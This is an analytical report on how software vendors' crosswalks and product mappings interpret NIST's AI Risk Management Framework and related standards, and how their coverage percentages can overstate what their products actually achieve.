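# How tool vendors shape what voluntary AI risk frameworks mean in practice

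## What the frameworks ask for and who sells tools to meet them

A voluntary framework for AI risk is published guidance that no law obliges an organisation to follow, although laws and contracts may refer to it. The best-known American example is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It consists mostly of outcomes that a well-run organisation should achieve, such as knowing which AI systems it runs, having tested them, and having someone senior answer for them. NIST does not prescribe how to achieve these outcomes, and software companies sell tools for doing so. They publish product mappings, which are tables that match a product's features to individual outcomes, and customers can cite these tables as a sign of progress. If the tables steer organisations toward the risks that software handles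 well, vendors strongly influence what the framework means in practice.

### The NIST framework

Congress called for the NIST framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes it as voluntary and suitable for organisations of any size in any sector. More than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to the overview in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023.

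The document's Core lists outcomes under four headings, which NIST calls functions. Govern covers the organisation's policies, lines of responsibility and staff training. Map covers a particular AI system in its setting, including what the system is for, whom it could affect and how badly. Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers what the organisation does about the results, from fixing a fault to switching the system off. Each function divides into categories, and each category into subcategories, which are the outcomes themselves. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) has 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Govern has 6 categories and 19 subcategories, Map has 5 and 18, Measure has 4 and 22, and Manage has 4 and 13.

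NIST deliberately built its framework around outcomes rather than controls. A control is a specific safeguard or procedure, such as requiring two people to approve every model release. A bank that scores loans and a hospital that runs a chatbot both need to decide how much risk they will tolerate, but one procedure is unlikely to suit both. NIST's *Appendix D*, which lists the aims that guided the drafting, therefore calls for a framework that is "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive", applies to any AI technology and works under any legal regime. Another aim is to take advantage of existing standards, methods and tools, so the plan included outside products from the start. A companion Playbook suggests actions, which are also voluntary.

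This flexibility leaves the framework vague. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who works on AI regulation, said in VentureBeat's *NIST releases new AI risk management framework for trustworthy AI* that "in practical terms, it doesn't mean very much". Vendors sell something more definite, which is what a compliance officer with 72 outcomes to address by a deadline wants.

How much vendors can supply depends on the outcome. Govern 1.6 calls for mechanisms "to inventory AI systems", and software can do most of this. It can scan cloud accounts and network traffic for AI services, give each system an entry with an owner and a purpose, and flag new ones as they appear. Software can do less for Manage 1.1, which calls for a decision on whether the system achieves its purposes and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". It can route that question to a committee, collect the signatures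 and store the minutes, but people still make the decision and hold the authority to stop a profitable system. In Govern 2.3, NIST asks executive leadership to take responsibility for such choices.

Most of the 72 outcomes lie between these two. About half explicitly call for some kind of documentation, which software can easily store whatever its quality. Under Map 3.2, for example, an organisation should examine and document the potential costs of AI errors, including non-monetary costs. The database entry for a completed form looks the same whether someone thought about it for a week or a minute.

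NIST offers no official certificate for following its framework. In its initial draft of March 2022, the agency warned against using the framework "in any way to certify an AI system". The finished text would also make a poor basis for a certificate, because NIST writes that the actions in the Core "do not constitute a checklist" and lets organisations select among the categories and subcategories. Two companies can therefore both follow the framework while doing largely different things, and an auditor has no fixed list to test them against. Sellers offer substitutes for an official certificate. The audit firm I.S. Partners acknowledges in *NIST AI RMF* that there is no formal certification, but tells organisations that they can "demonstrate compliance" through self-assessment. The RAI Institute runs its own certification programme, which it describes as aligned with the framework.

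Version 1.0 remains current while NIST revises it, partly because the White House instructed it to remove certain topics. NIST also released a concept note in April 2026 for a version aimed at operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" (AI) with "Super Intelligence" (SI), according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The framework keeps its old name, even on NIST's renamed topic page, *Super intelligence*.

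### The twelve generative AI risks

The Core names few specific dangers, so organisations turn to the Generative AI Profile of July 2024, formally NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), for those. A profile applies the framework to one setting or technology. This one covers models that produce text, images, audio or code, and defines twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

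| Risk | What NIST means by it |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a model presents with confidence, often called hallucination |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Easier production of material that incites, threatens, or recommends self-harm or crime |
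| Data privacy | Leaks, unauthorised use or de-anonymisation of personal and sensitive data |
| Environmental impacts | Damage to ecosystems from the computing that models need |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, uneven performance between groups or languages, and outputs that are too much alike |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system, unwarranted aversion to it, or emotional entanglement with it |
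| Information integrity | Cheaper misinformation and disinformation on a large scale |
| Information security | Easier hacking with AI's help, and new openings for attacks on AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading and/or abusive content | Synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults without their consent |
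| Value chain and component integration | Third-party data or components that nobody has properly vetted or can trace |

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), which compares NIST's framework with ISO/IEC 42001 and the European Union's AI Act, counts more than two hundred suggested actions for these risks in the profile. Most of the actions fall under governance, content provenance, pre-release testing and incident disclosure, the four areas to which the public working group that advised NIST limited itself.

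NIST also limited the list to risks with an evidence base in 2024, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The list therefore includes help with biological weapons but not loss of human control over AI. If a vendor's product mapping omits a risk that is also missing from NIST's list, the vendor may just have followed NIST.

### ISO/IEC 42001

The standard that companies can certify against is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run and keep improving its AI work. As Dhiman describes it, an annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives, and the organisation must carry out a risk assessment, plus an impact assessment for systems that could seriously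 affect people. Accredited bodies audit the organisation and issue a certificate, typically valid for three years with an audit every year in between. The certificate covers the organisation's processes rather than any single AI system, and the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. Unlike the NIST framework, though, it gives sellers of compliance tools a definite goal to help customers reach, a certificate they can show to others.

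### Four kinds of seller

The market is young and growing fast. Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises both buyers and makers of this software, forecast in August that organisations would spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026, up 83 per cent from 2025. Its breakdown follows, in millions of US dollars.

| Segment | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI application security | 508 | 851 |
| AI usage control | 433 | 749 |
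| AI governance platforms | 275 | 462 |
| AI gateways | 251 | 429 |
| Other | 1,368 | 2,292 |
| Total | 2,835 | 4,783 |

AI governance platforms are the products closest to the frameworks. They keep an inventory of AI systems, send proposed uses through an approval process, record risk assessments and store evidence. Gartner's *AI Governance Platforms Reviews and Ratings* lists 54 of them. The features Gartner treats as mandatory include an AI inventory, evidence collection and a library of rules and frameworks, such as the NIST framework and ISO 42001. The buyers are responsible for AI policy, risk or compliance in large organisations. Trustible says its platform, one of those listed, is for "AI governance professionals" rather than data scientists. The platform has mappings to more than ten regulatory frameworks.

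The size of this segment is uncertain. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (February 2026) forecast $492 million in AI governance spending for 2026, compared with the $275 million for platforms in the firm's August table. The February figure may cover more than platforms, but Gartner does not reconcile the two in either release.

Vendors sell AI security products to a different department, the one that defends the company's networks and data. Application security tools protect AI applications from attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack a model that reads it. Usage control tools monitor which AI services employees use and what data they send. Gateways sit between a company's software and the models it calls, and filter traffic in both directions. Together, these three segments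 come to about $1.2 billion in 2026, more than four times the figure for governance platforms. Software Strategies Blog counted $790 million in funding over 11 weeks for six start-ups that secure AI agents. In August 2026, the established vendor Varonis added a feature meant to stop agents that drift from their stated purpose.

Cloud providers sell compliance dashboards, usually to customers who already keep their data and software with them. These dashboards show how the customer's settings on the provider's service compare with a chosen framework. One example is Microsoft Purview, which finds and classifies sensitive data, applies policies to it and produces audit reports. Purview is also first in Gartner's list of governance platforms, so the two groups overlap. Gartner gives no separate figure for the dashboards, but it expects large vendors to keep their lead in governance platforms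 and gateways by adding AI features to systems that customers already own.

Compliance automation comes from the older business of security audits. The software connects to a company's cloud accounts and other systems, gathers evidence that controls are working, and prepares it for an auditor or a customer. Typical buyers are firms whose business customers demand proof of good security before signing a contract. Sprinto, one such vendor, advertises more than 300 integrations, support for over 200 standards and 3,000 client organisations in 75 countries. Audit firms such as I.S. Partners charge for examining the evidence. Gartner has no line for this group either, so its total leaves out an unknown part of what companies spend on showing that they follow a framework.

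Many customers buy from more than one group. Gartner forecasts that large enterprises will use an average of ten products for governance, risk and compliance by 2028, up from eight in 2025.

### The narrowing claim

The narrowing claim is that product mappings shift attention and money toward risks that have products and away from the rest. For this to be true, products must cover some risks much better than others, and organisations must give the covered risks a larger share of their effort than they would without the mappings, leaving less for the other risks. Uneven coverage alone is not enough, because a company might buy software for its inventory and spend the hours it saves on the harder question of which systems to stop.

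Market figures cannot show whether companies neglect judgement, because they record only purchases. Directors can turn down a launch without buying a software licence, so even a company that took great care over such decisions would appear to neglect them.

Comparing similar organisations before and after some of them adopted a product mapping would give better evidence for the claim. The claim would gain support if adopters then spent less staff time on outcomes without a product, dropped unmapped risks from their registers, or declared the framework complete because a vendor's table was full. Under Measure 1.1 of the framework, organisations should document the risks they will not or cannot measure. If adopters left that record empty more often than comparable organisations did, that would be direct evidence of the narrowing.

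The claim would be weaker if adopters handled the outcomes that need judgement at least as well as other organisations did. It would also be weaker if organisations that had never seen a vendor's table had the same gaps, because the cause would then lie elsewhere, perhaps in NIST's text or a shortage of methods.

In the second quarter of 2025, Gartner surveyed 360 organisations and found that those with AI governance platforms were 3.4 times more likely to achieve high effectiveness in AI governance. This seems to favour the vendors, but it is unclear whether the platforms caused the difference, because organisations that already govern AI well may be the ones that buy them. Gartner's release also doesn't define "effectiveness" or break it down by risk, so an organisation could score highly while neglecting the risks its platform doesn't cover.

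No published study appears to measure the shift directly. Dhiman makes a related argument that the crosswalks now in common use (tables that match one document's elements to another's) are incomplete and in places misleading, because they treat a law, a voluntary framework and a certifiable standard as near substitutes. This gives a reason to expect that people who rely on the tables will miss things, but Dhiman based the argument on a reading of the documents and did not observe how organisations use the tables.

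## How a crosswalk turns a framework outcome into a product setting

To make a product mapping, a vendor or consultant splits a framework into rows, chooses a product feature for each one, and sometimes labels how well the two match. They then count the filled rows and publish the count as a coverage claim. Every step requires judgement, and part of an outcome can go missing without leaving a visible gap in the finished table.

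### Splitting the framework into rows

Some crosswalks don't use NIST's 72 subcategories as their rows, though these are the obvious choice. The Art of Service's *Cross-Framework Mapping*, a commercial database, lists 52 controls in the NIST framework. The same vendor's *NIST AI 600-1* reduces the Generative AI Profile's more than two hundred suggested actions to 8 controls.

A crosswalk can hide gaps when each row covers a whole category of outcomes. INCITS, an American standards committee, uses such rows in *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* (2025), which compares the NIST framework with a standard for assessing the impact of AI systems. Govern 1 is a single row, although it contains seven outcomes that range from understanding the law to retiring AI systems safely. INCITS matches that row to clauses on reporting, monitoring and review, so a reader cannot tell whether the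 standard addresses retiring a system.

Crosswalk rows can also be too small. In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (usually known by its report number, IR 8477), Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) set out NIST's method for crosswalks in cybersecurity and privacy. They note that mapping a document's thousand smallest elements may take more time than anyone has and produce detail that nobody wants. They advise mappers to write down who will use the table and for what, because readers otherwise have to guess what a match means.

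Mappers also shorten NIST's sentences to fit the crosswalk table, which can change what a row requires. The FSI Agent Governance Framework's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework Crosswalk* is an extreme case. The FSI framework, published on GitHub, is a set of controls for financial firms' AI agents in Microsoft 365. The table below compares four of the crosswalk's rows with NIST's wording.

| Outcome | What NIST asks for | The project's version | The project's verdict |
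|---|---|---|---|
| Manage 1.1 | Decide whether the system achieves its purposes and should go ahead | "Prioritized risks addressed" | Full coverage |
| Map 5.2 | Regularly consult people involved with the system about its impacts | "Environmental impact considered" | Not applicable |
| Measure 2.9 | Explain, validate and document the model | "Environmental impact evaluated" | Not applicable |
| Map 3.5 | Define, assess and document human oversight | "Data provenance documented" | Not addressed |

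The project's version of Manage 1.1 omits the decision on whether to go ahead with a system, but the row still gets full marks. These look like mistakes rather than a sales tactic. The project also lists a Govern 4.4, which does not exist in the NIST framework. A firm that adopted the project's controls might still have human oversight, because the project lists a human-in-the-loop procedure against other rows. But an auditor who relied on the table could not tell whether the firm had achieved the four outcomes as NIST wrote them.

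### Choosing a feature

A cloud provider's software can check how a system is configured, but not the intentions behind the configuration. The basic unit of Google Cloud's compliance dashboard, Compliance Manager, is the "cloud control", a set of rules that a computer can test, such as an access policy or an encryption setting. According to Google's documentation, the mapping defines how one or more of these controls "satisfy" a requirement.

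This works well when the requirement is about a setting, but badly for an outcome such as Govern 4.1, in which NIST asks for policies and practices that foster critical thinking and a safety-first mindset. No access policy achieves that, so someone who wants to fill the row has to look for the nearest thing the product can check, perhaps a record that staff completed a training course.

Scarfone and colleagues leave the mapping of individual configuration settings outside the scope of their method. They treat settings as fundamentally different from requirements written in ordinary language, because software can express a setting exactly, while people have to interpret a requirement.

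They offer a format that would suit many product mappings. In a "supportive" mapping, the mapper states that one thing helps achieve another, in whole or in part. The mapper can add whether the first is an example of how to achieve the second, an essential component of it, or a prerequisite for it. In one of NIST's own tables, a service that issues digital certificates is listed as an example of how to support an outcome on managing credentials, and a sentence beside the row explains how it helps. A customer who reads such a row learns that other products could also work, and that the feature may achieve only part of the outcome.

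### Labelling the match

The simplest crosswalk pairs items without labeling how they relate, so the reader has to work out whether they are the same, overlap slightly, or merely concern the same subject. IR 8477 offers five labels for these relationships, drawn from set theory. In the table below, A is a framework outcome and B is the control that someone has matched to it.

| Label | Meaning | If an organisation does all of B, has it achieved A? |
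|---|---|---|
| Equal | A and B are the same, though the wording may differ | Yes |
| Subset of | B contains everything in A, and more | Yes |
| Superset of | A contains everything in B, and more | In part |
| Intersects with | A and B overlap, and each has content the other lacks | In part |
| No relationship | A and B do not overlap | No |

"Intersects with" describes a partial match. The mapper also states a basis for the label, which can be the wording of the two items, their meaning, or the results of carrying them out. The basis can change the label. For example, two NIST outcomes on credentials are almost identical, but one has "users" where the other has "individuals". They intersect if the mapper compares wording, but they are equal if the mapper compares meaning and takes the two words to mean the same people.

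The Secure Controls Framework, the SCF Council's catalogue of security and compliance controls, applies these labels to NIST's AI outcomes. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2026) compares results throughout. Of the 76 rows from the start of Govern 1 to Govern 3.2, 64 (84 per cent) are partial matches, 11 are subsets and 1 is equal. IR 8477 recommends set labels for pairs of documents with relatively few partial matches, so NIST's AI outcomes apparently fit poorly into a catalogue of existing controls.

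The SCF Council also scores the strength of each match. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* explains the scale, on which 1 is nominal, 5 moderate and 10 strong. Of the 64 partial matches, 52 score 5. The other 12 score 8, and all of them involve controls on written documentation, standard operating procedures or operational security.

Four of the eleven outcomes from Govern 1.1 to Govern 3.1 have only partial matches. They concern the inventory of AI systems, the retirement of systems, staff training and executive responsibility. The catalogue includes a control for keeping an inventory, but in Govern 1.6 NIST also asks the organisation to fund and staff this work according to its risk priorities, and the control leaves this out.

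The remaining seven outcomes each have at least one "subset" label, which should mean that the control covers the whole outcome. But in six of the seven, the control does not mention AI. Under Govern 3.1, for example, a diverse team should inform decisions about AI risk. The SCF Council labels this outcome a subset of a control on development strategies, contracts and procurement. A company could manage procurement well and still leave every decision about AI risk to three engineers with the same background.

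One problem is that carrying out a general control doesn't guarantee that a company has done the more specific work mapped to it. For example, NIST's Generative AI Profile suggests a plan for testing whether a model could help someone misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) information. In an earlier edition of its mapping to the Profile, the Secure Controls Framework (SCF) Council labelled this a subset of its general control on AI testing and gave the relationship the maximum strength of 10. These tests are a kind of AI testing, but a company can test its models for accuracy every day and never test them for CBRN misuse.

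The labels are still useful because they give critics a specific claim to dispute. Without them, the 64 partial matches would look the same as equal ones in the table.

### Who writes the crosswalks on NIST's list

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists twelve crosswalks, several by NIST and the rest submitted by others. Most come from public bodies and standards committees, including INCITS and agencies in Singapore, Japan and South Korea, and one comes from the University of California, Berkeley. Microsoft supplied the crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard companies can certify against. BSA, a trade group for software companies, supplied one to its own framework for building trust in AI.

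NIST staff review each submitted crosswalk against three conditions. The crosswalk must accurately reflect the AI framework, it must not contain or amount to an advertisement for a product or service, and the resource it maps to the framework must be free to use online. A listing does not mean that NIST endorses the resource or that either document covers everything in the other. NIST's rules would exclude a typical product mapping, but vendors can publish one on their own websites, where the conditions do not apply.

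The review does not guarantee a close match in every row. In NIST's copy of the Microsoft crosswalk, Govern 1.7, which covers shutting systems down and phasing them out safely, appears opposite a single clause, "AI system operation and monitoring". Monitoring can help an organisation decide when to retire a system, but NIST's Generative AI Profile also suggests considering how long to keep the data, whether it could leak afterwards, which other systems depend on the one being retired, and whether users have become emotionally attached to it. The crosswalk has only clause titles and no labels, so a reader would need a copy of the standard to check whether the clause covers any of this.

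It also contains clerical errors. Clause B.2.2 is titled "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another, and B.3.2 also has two titles. Microsoft worked from the final draft of the standard, which may explain some discrepancies with the published version, but not why one clause number has two titles.

Other mappers treat the same outcome differently. The Secure Controls Framework has five partial matches for Govern 1.7, all with a strength of 5. They include the secure disposal of equipment, the proper transfer or archiving of data, and reviews of outdated technology. The FSI Agent Governance Framework matches the outcome to a playbook for decommissioning agents and lists the coverage as full. The playbook is at least about the right subject. But if the three mappings were reduced to tables of ticks, Govern 1.7 would have a tick in each, whether the tick stood for a clause on monitoring,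 five partial matches or a dedicated procedure.

### EPC Group's 47 of 72

EPC Group's *NIST AI RMF Microsoft Stack Implementation Guide 2026* (2026) contains a good example of a coverage claim, partly because the firm is unusually open about the claim's limits. EPC Group, a consultancy that sets up Microsoft products for large organisations, maintains a crosswalk of all 72 NIST subcategories. It reports that 47 of them, or 65 per cent, map to a specific Microsoft platform setting, and describes the other 25 as matters of process and documentation.

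The guide's five sample rows involve Purview and several other Microsoft products, including Foundry, for building and testing AI applications; Sentinel, for detecting and responding to security incidents; and Defender for Cloud Apps, for monitoring online services.

| Outcome | EPC Group's match | What the customer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.1: understand, manage and document legal requirements | Purview assessments for the regulations in scope | Decide which regulations are in scope and understand them |
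| Govern 1.6: inventory AI systems | Discovery in Purview, plus an inventory kept by an AI "Center of Excellence" | Find AI that Microsoft's tools miss, and fund the work |
| Govern 2.1: document roles and lines of communication | A charter for the Center of Excellence, plus a governance team in Microsoft Teams | Make sure that staff understand their roles |
| Measure 2.11: evaluate fairness and bias | Foundry evaluations with documented results | Decide which groups to compare and what difference is acceptable |
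| Manage 4.3: communicate and respond to incidents and errors | Sentinel playbooks, plus Defender for Cloud Apps | Catch errors that trigger no security alert, such as an unfair loan decision |

In the first row, the software can store a list of regulations and track the customer's progress against each. This covers "documented" and part of "managed", but a person still has to understand the regulations.

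The inventory row is the strongest of the five because discovery software can find AI systems that nobody had reported. But half of the match is a list that the customer's own committee keeps. EPC Group also recommends a custom inventory for AI from companies other than Microsoft. In its experience, a Fortune 500 company typically discovers 30 to 150 outside AI vendors.

The row on roles hardly involves a setting. People write the charter, and a team in Microsoft Teams is a place to talk. If EPC Group counts this row among its 47, it is using the term "specific Microsoft platform setting" loosely.

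EPC Group presents the outcomes in NIST's wording but shortens four of the five. Measure 2.11 loses only a cross-reference to the Map function, but the other cuts matter more. Govern 1.6 loses the part about resourcing the inventory according to risk priorities, Govern 2.1 loses the requirement that roles be clear to people throughout the organisation, and Manage 4.3 loses the part about telling affected communities about incidents. These missing parts depend mainly on people rather than software, so leaving them out makes the product settings seem to match the outcomes more closely than they do.

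Foundry can run fairness tests, but the result depends on what the customer asks it to test. Under Measure 2.11, NIST suggests comparing a system's performance across demographic groups, testing it in the field with members of those groups, and working directly with communities that the system might affect. A company could complete a Foundry evaluation and record the result without doing the field testing or working with those communities.

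Incident response shows how a broad requirement becomes a specific service. EPC Group says the Manage function requires, among other things, "continuous monitoring of AI behavior". Its standard service is Sentinel monitoring "during business hours (Central)", meaning US Central Time. The software presumably keeps collecting alerts overnight, but under the standard service nobody at EPC Group reads them until morning.

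On another page, EPC Group also adds a requirement that is not in NIST's text. It tells customers that the Map function requires an "AI System Card" for each system, a one-page summary of the system's purpose, training data, performance, limitations and owner. It offers a template for the card that fills itself in from Purview. NIST asks organisations to document much of this information but lets them choose the format. A customer who first learns about the framework from EPC Group could easily mistake the card for a NIST requirement.

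EPC Group cautions in its own guide that no match counts until someone has tested the control and entered the date and result. By that standard, a new customer starts with zero coverage, and 47 is the number of rows in which a Microsoft setting might eventually contribute some evidence. The firm offers a template with 13 of the subcategories and blank columns for the control's owner, the location of the evidence, the test date and the result. Elsewhere, it also acknowledges that the framework requires organisational controls that do not depend on any technology vendor.

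A crosswalk can also serve as marketing. EPC Group advertises its mapping of its methods to NIST's framework and other standards as "The skepticism killer". A doubtful executive is more likely to remember the figure 47 out of 72 than the condition about test dates.

In the guide, EPC Group allows three to six weeks for configuring Microsoft's platform, two to three for designing the customer's governance and two to four for documentation. Configuration gets the most time, which fits the narrowing claim, but the evidence is weak. Configuration may simply take longer than the other work, and some customers might have spent no time on governance without the project.

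### What the percentage measures

EPC Group's 65 per cent is the share of outcomes that have a setting, 47 of the 72. Readers could easily mistake it for the share of the framework that the settings achieve. Calculating that share would require scoring how much of each outcome its setting achieves, from 0 for nothing to 1 for all of it, and averaging the 72 scores. If the 47 settings achieve an average share *s* of their outcomes, and the other 25 outcomes score zero, the result is 47 × *s* ÷ 72.

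Suppose, as an illustration, that each setting achieves a quarter of its outcome. The 47 settings would then equal 11.75 complete outcomes, and true coverage would be about 16 per cent. If each achieved half, coverage would be about 33 per cent. It would reach 65 per cent only if every setting achieved its whole outcome. Nobody has measured the real share. EPC Group's sample rows have no labels for the strength of each match, so the count of 47 is compatible with any of these results.

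The calculation also treats all outcomes as equally important. Keeping an inventory of AI systems and deciding to stop a dangerous one each count as one outcome out of 72. If the 25 outcomes without a setting each counted twice as much as the others, perfect settings would cover 47 of 97 points, or 48 per cent.

A mapper can also raise the percentage by shrinking the total. The FSI Agent Governance Framework claims full coverage of 63 subcategories, which is 87.5 per cent of NIST's 72. It sets aside five subcategories as not addressed, mostly because they concern the development of large AI systems, and two more as not applicable. Excluding all seven leaves 65 and raises the result to 97 per cent, which the project calls "effective coverage". It mistakenly describes the two subcategories it marks as not applicable as environmental, but they concern consulting people and explaining the model.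 Excluding them because of this misreading raised the project's score.

Leaving out irrelevant outcomes can be reasonable. NIST lets organisations select among them, and a bank that buys a finished AI agent had little influence over how the developer trained it. The project openly lists its exclusions. But it recommends the 97 per cent figure to external auditors as a sign of "substantive alignment", and an auditor would have to compare the rows with NIST's original text to find the problem.

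### Why matches cannot be chained

When matches are only partial, a company that has mapped its product to one framework cannot assume that the mapping also holds for another. A setting may match part of a NIST outcome, and that outcome may match part of an article of a law, without the setting matching the article.

Suppose product setting A does four things, numbered 1 to 4. Framework outcome B consists of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and legal requirement C consists of 5, 6 and 7.

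- A = {1, 2, 3, 4}
- B = {3, 4, 5, 6}
- C = {5, 6, 7}

A and B share 3 and 4, and B and C share 5 and 6, but A and C share nothing. A company could therefore switch on the setting and make no progress towards the legal requirement, even though the mappings from A to B and from B to C were both accurate.

A chain of mappings works when each item lies wholly inside the next. If everything in A is in B, and everything in B is in C, then everything in A is in C. If even one match is partial, that conclusion no longer follows. A and C may still overlap, but someone has to compare them directly to find out.

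Scarfone and colleagues similarly caution against assuming that A supports B in the same way that B supports C, because each mapping has its own purpose and assumptions. They also advise against automatically converting partial matches into statements of support. The label "intersects with" means that two items overlap but doesn't specify how, so an expert has to look at the pair again.

In the Secure Controls Framework, a chain of matches could lead to evidence that has little to do with the original outcome. One of the five partial matches for Govern 1.7 is a control on disposing of equipment so that nobody can recover the information on it. Another framework's rule on destroying old hard drives would match that control closely. Software that joined the two rows would then present proof of hard-drive destruction as evidence that a company had retired an AI system safely. Destroying the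 drives might be a small part of retiring the system, or no part of it if the company only rented the system from a cloud provider.

The more frameworks a vendor covers, the more tempting it is to link them in chains through a central catalogue instead of comparing them directly. The Art of Service advertises 700 frameworks and more than 323,000 mappings. That many frameworks form 244,650 possible pairs, far more than experts could compare by hand, while linking each framework to a central catalogue takes only 700 comparisons. The company may not use chains at all, and it shows the mappings it considered and rejected, which is a useful safeguard.

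EPC Group maps NIST's subcategories to articles of the European Union's AI Act "so most controls double-cover both frameworks". That may be true of a written policy that EPC Group drafted with both texts in mind. But a Microsoft setting that achieves only part of a NIST outcome does not necessarily satisfy the AI Act article mapped to that outcome.

### Google Cloud and the twelve generative AI risks

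Google's Compliance Manager includes a built-in framework called "NIST AI 600-1 Privacy Controls", after the document number of the Generative AI Profile. Google Cloud's reference page lists 16 of the profile's suggested actions under this heading. Only two of these actions have settings, four in all.

| NIST's suggested action | Risks that NIST attaches to it | Google Cloud's settings |
|---|---|---|
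| Categorise AI content by the rights that third parties hold in it | Data privacy; intellectual property; value chain and component integration | Filter sensitive data with Model Armor; label datasets by sensitivity |
| Use anonymisation or similar techniques so that AI content is harder to link to individuals | Data privacy; human-AI configuration | Turn on discovery of sensitive data; detect personal data in training data |

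Going by the labels NIST attaches to these actions, four of the profile's twelve risks get a setting: data privacy, intellectual property, human-AI configuration, and value chain and component integration. The eight without one are CBRN information, confabulation, dangerous or violent content, environmental impacts, harmful bias, information integrity, information security, and obscene or abusive content.

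Even counting four overstates the mapping's coverage, because all four settings find, label or filter sensitive data. None of them recognises a copyrighted song or stops an employee from relying too heavily on a chatbot. In practice, Google's mapping covers little besides data privacy, and that only partly. For example, detecting personal data in a training set is a sensible first step, but someone still has to anonymise it.

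Google calls these "privacy controls", so it doesn't claim to cover all twelve risks, but the selection is broader than the name suggests. Two of the 14 actions without a setting mention CBRN information, and one of those calls for checking training data for it, as well as for bias, violence and obscenity. A customer who sees "NIST AI 600-1" on a list of available frameworks might reasonably expect some help with these risks.

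A row can be empty even when a relevant product exists. Google lists no setting for another of the 14 actions, detecting personal or sensitive data in a model's output, but a Model Armor filter for sensitive data appears elsewhere in the same mapping and seems relevant. So the mapping understates what Google's products can do in at least one place, while other mappings overstate it. Google's mapping of the older NIST Cybersecurity Framework, on the same page, is much fuller.

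### Letting software write the controls

Vendors have begun to automate the first steps. Microsoft (2025) announced a feature for Purview Compliance Manager that converts a PDF of a regulation into a template of "actionable controls". Customers can use the template to assess themselves, look for gaps and put controls in place. A public preview began in November 2025, and Microsoft later moved the planned general release from January to August 2026.

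Using software to write the crosswalk could help a small company that cannot afford a consultant. It might also produce better rows than some people do, because software that works through the whole document would be unlikely to skip a tedious clause or mistake an outcome about consulting people for one about the environment. If the framework is published, the software could keep the original sentence next to each control so that users could check the conversion.

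A requirement in ordinary language needs interpretation, and the customer may not notice that the software has supplied one. Suppose the software converts a duty to inform the people harmed by an AI error into a control that sends an alert to the security team. Once the customer sets up the alert, the assessment shows no gap, because it compares the company with the template, not the regulation. Microsoft's notice includes no figures on how often the conversion goes wrong. For mappings that people make by hand, IR 8477 recommends that other experts review a sample of the rows before the rest of the work begins. A customer could similarly check a few controls in a generated template against the original PDF.

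## Which AI risks have products and which do not

Companies can buy plenty of software that prevents data leaks or blocks attacks on AI systems, but much less that protects people outside the company, such as job applicants whom an AI system wrongly rejects. Vendors know about these harms, and some publish long catalogues that include them. But for many entries, the product is mainly a place to record work that people have to do themselves.

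### What makes a risk easy to sell a tool for

Four conditions make a sale easier:

- The harm falls on the buyer. Companies pay more readily to prevent their own losses than other people's.
- Software can detect the risk in the buyer's own systems, for example in prompts, network traffic or account settings.
- The fix installs quickly, without changing how the company makes decisions.
- A screen can show the result, such as the number of blocked attacks, so the manager who bought the tool can justify the expense.

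Data leakage meets all four. If an employee pastes a list of customers and their account numbers into a public chatbot, the company could lose those customers or face a fine. A browser extension or gateway can detect the account numbers before they leave the network, block the message and warn the employee. Nobody's job has to change, and a dashboard shows how many messages the tool blocked that week.

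When a hiring system rejects a qualified applicant, the applicant bears most of the loss. In the company's records, the mistake looks like a correct rejection because nobody finds out how the applicant would have done in the job. Software can compare rejection rates between groups if the company knows the applicants' sex, race or age. But fixing a disparity may mean retraining the system, changing the hiring criteria or going back to human screening.

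Tools to address environmental damage are also hard to sell. A company that rents a model from a cloud provider doesn't see how much water the provider's data centre uses for cooling, and it doesn't suffer the effects of a local shortage. Software can estimate and display emissions, but reducing them requires a business decision to use smaller models, cleaner power or less AI.

The conditions can change, especially when a law shifts some of the consequences of a harm to the buyer. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. *The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025) describes the law as unusually prescriptive because it requires a calculation of disparate impact, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Applicants still bear most of the harm, but employers now need a specific number. *PASTA* (Yang,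 Kim and Yoon, 2026) compares ten governance platforms and lists at least two, Credo AI and LumeNova, that support compliance with the law.

### The twelve risks compared

The table below applies the four conditions to the risks in NIST's Generative AI Profile, for a company that uses AI but does not develop it. The ratings are original analysis, not findings from a study. In the harm column, "yes" means that the buyer would bear much of the cost, including from fines, lawsuits and lost customers.

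| Risk | Harm falls on the buyer | Software can detect it in the buyer's systems | Fix installs quickly | Screen can show the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Confabulation | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Environmental impacts | No | Partly | No | Yes |
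| Harmful bias or homogenization | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Human-AI configuration | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Information integrity | No | No | Partly | Partly |
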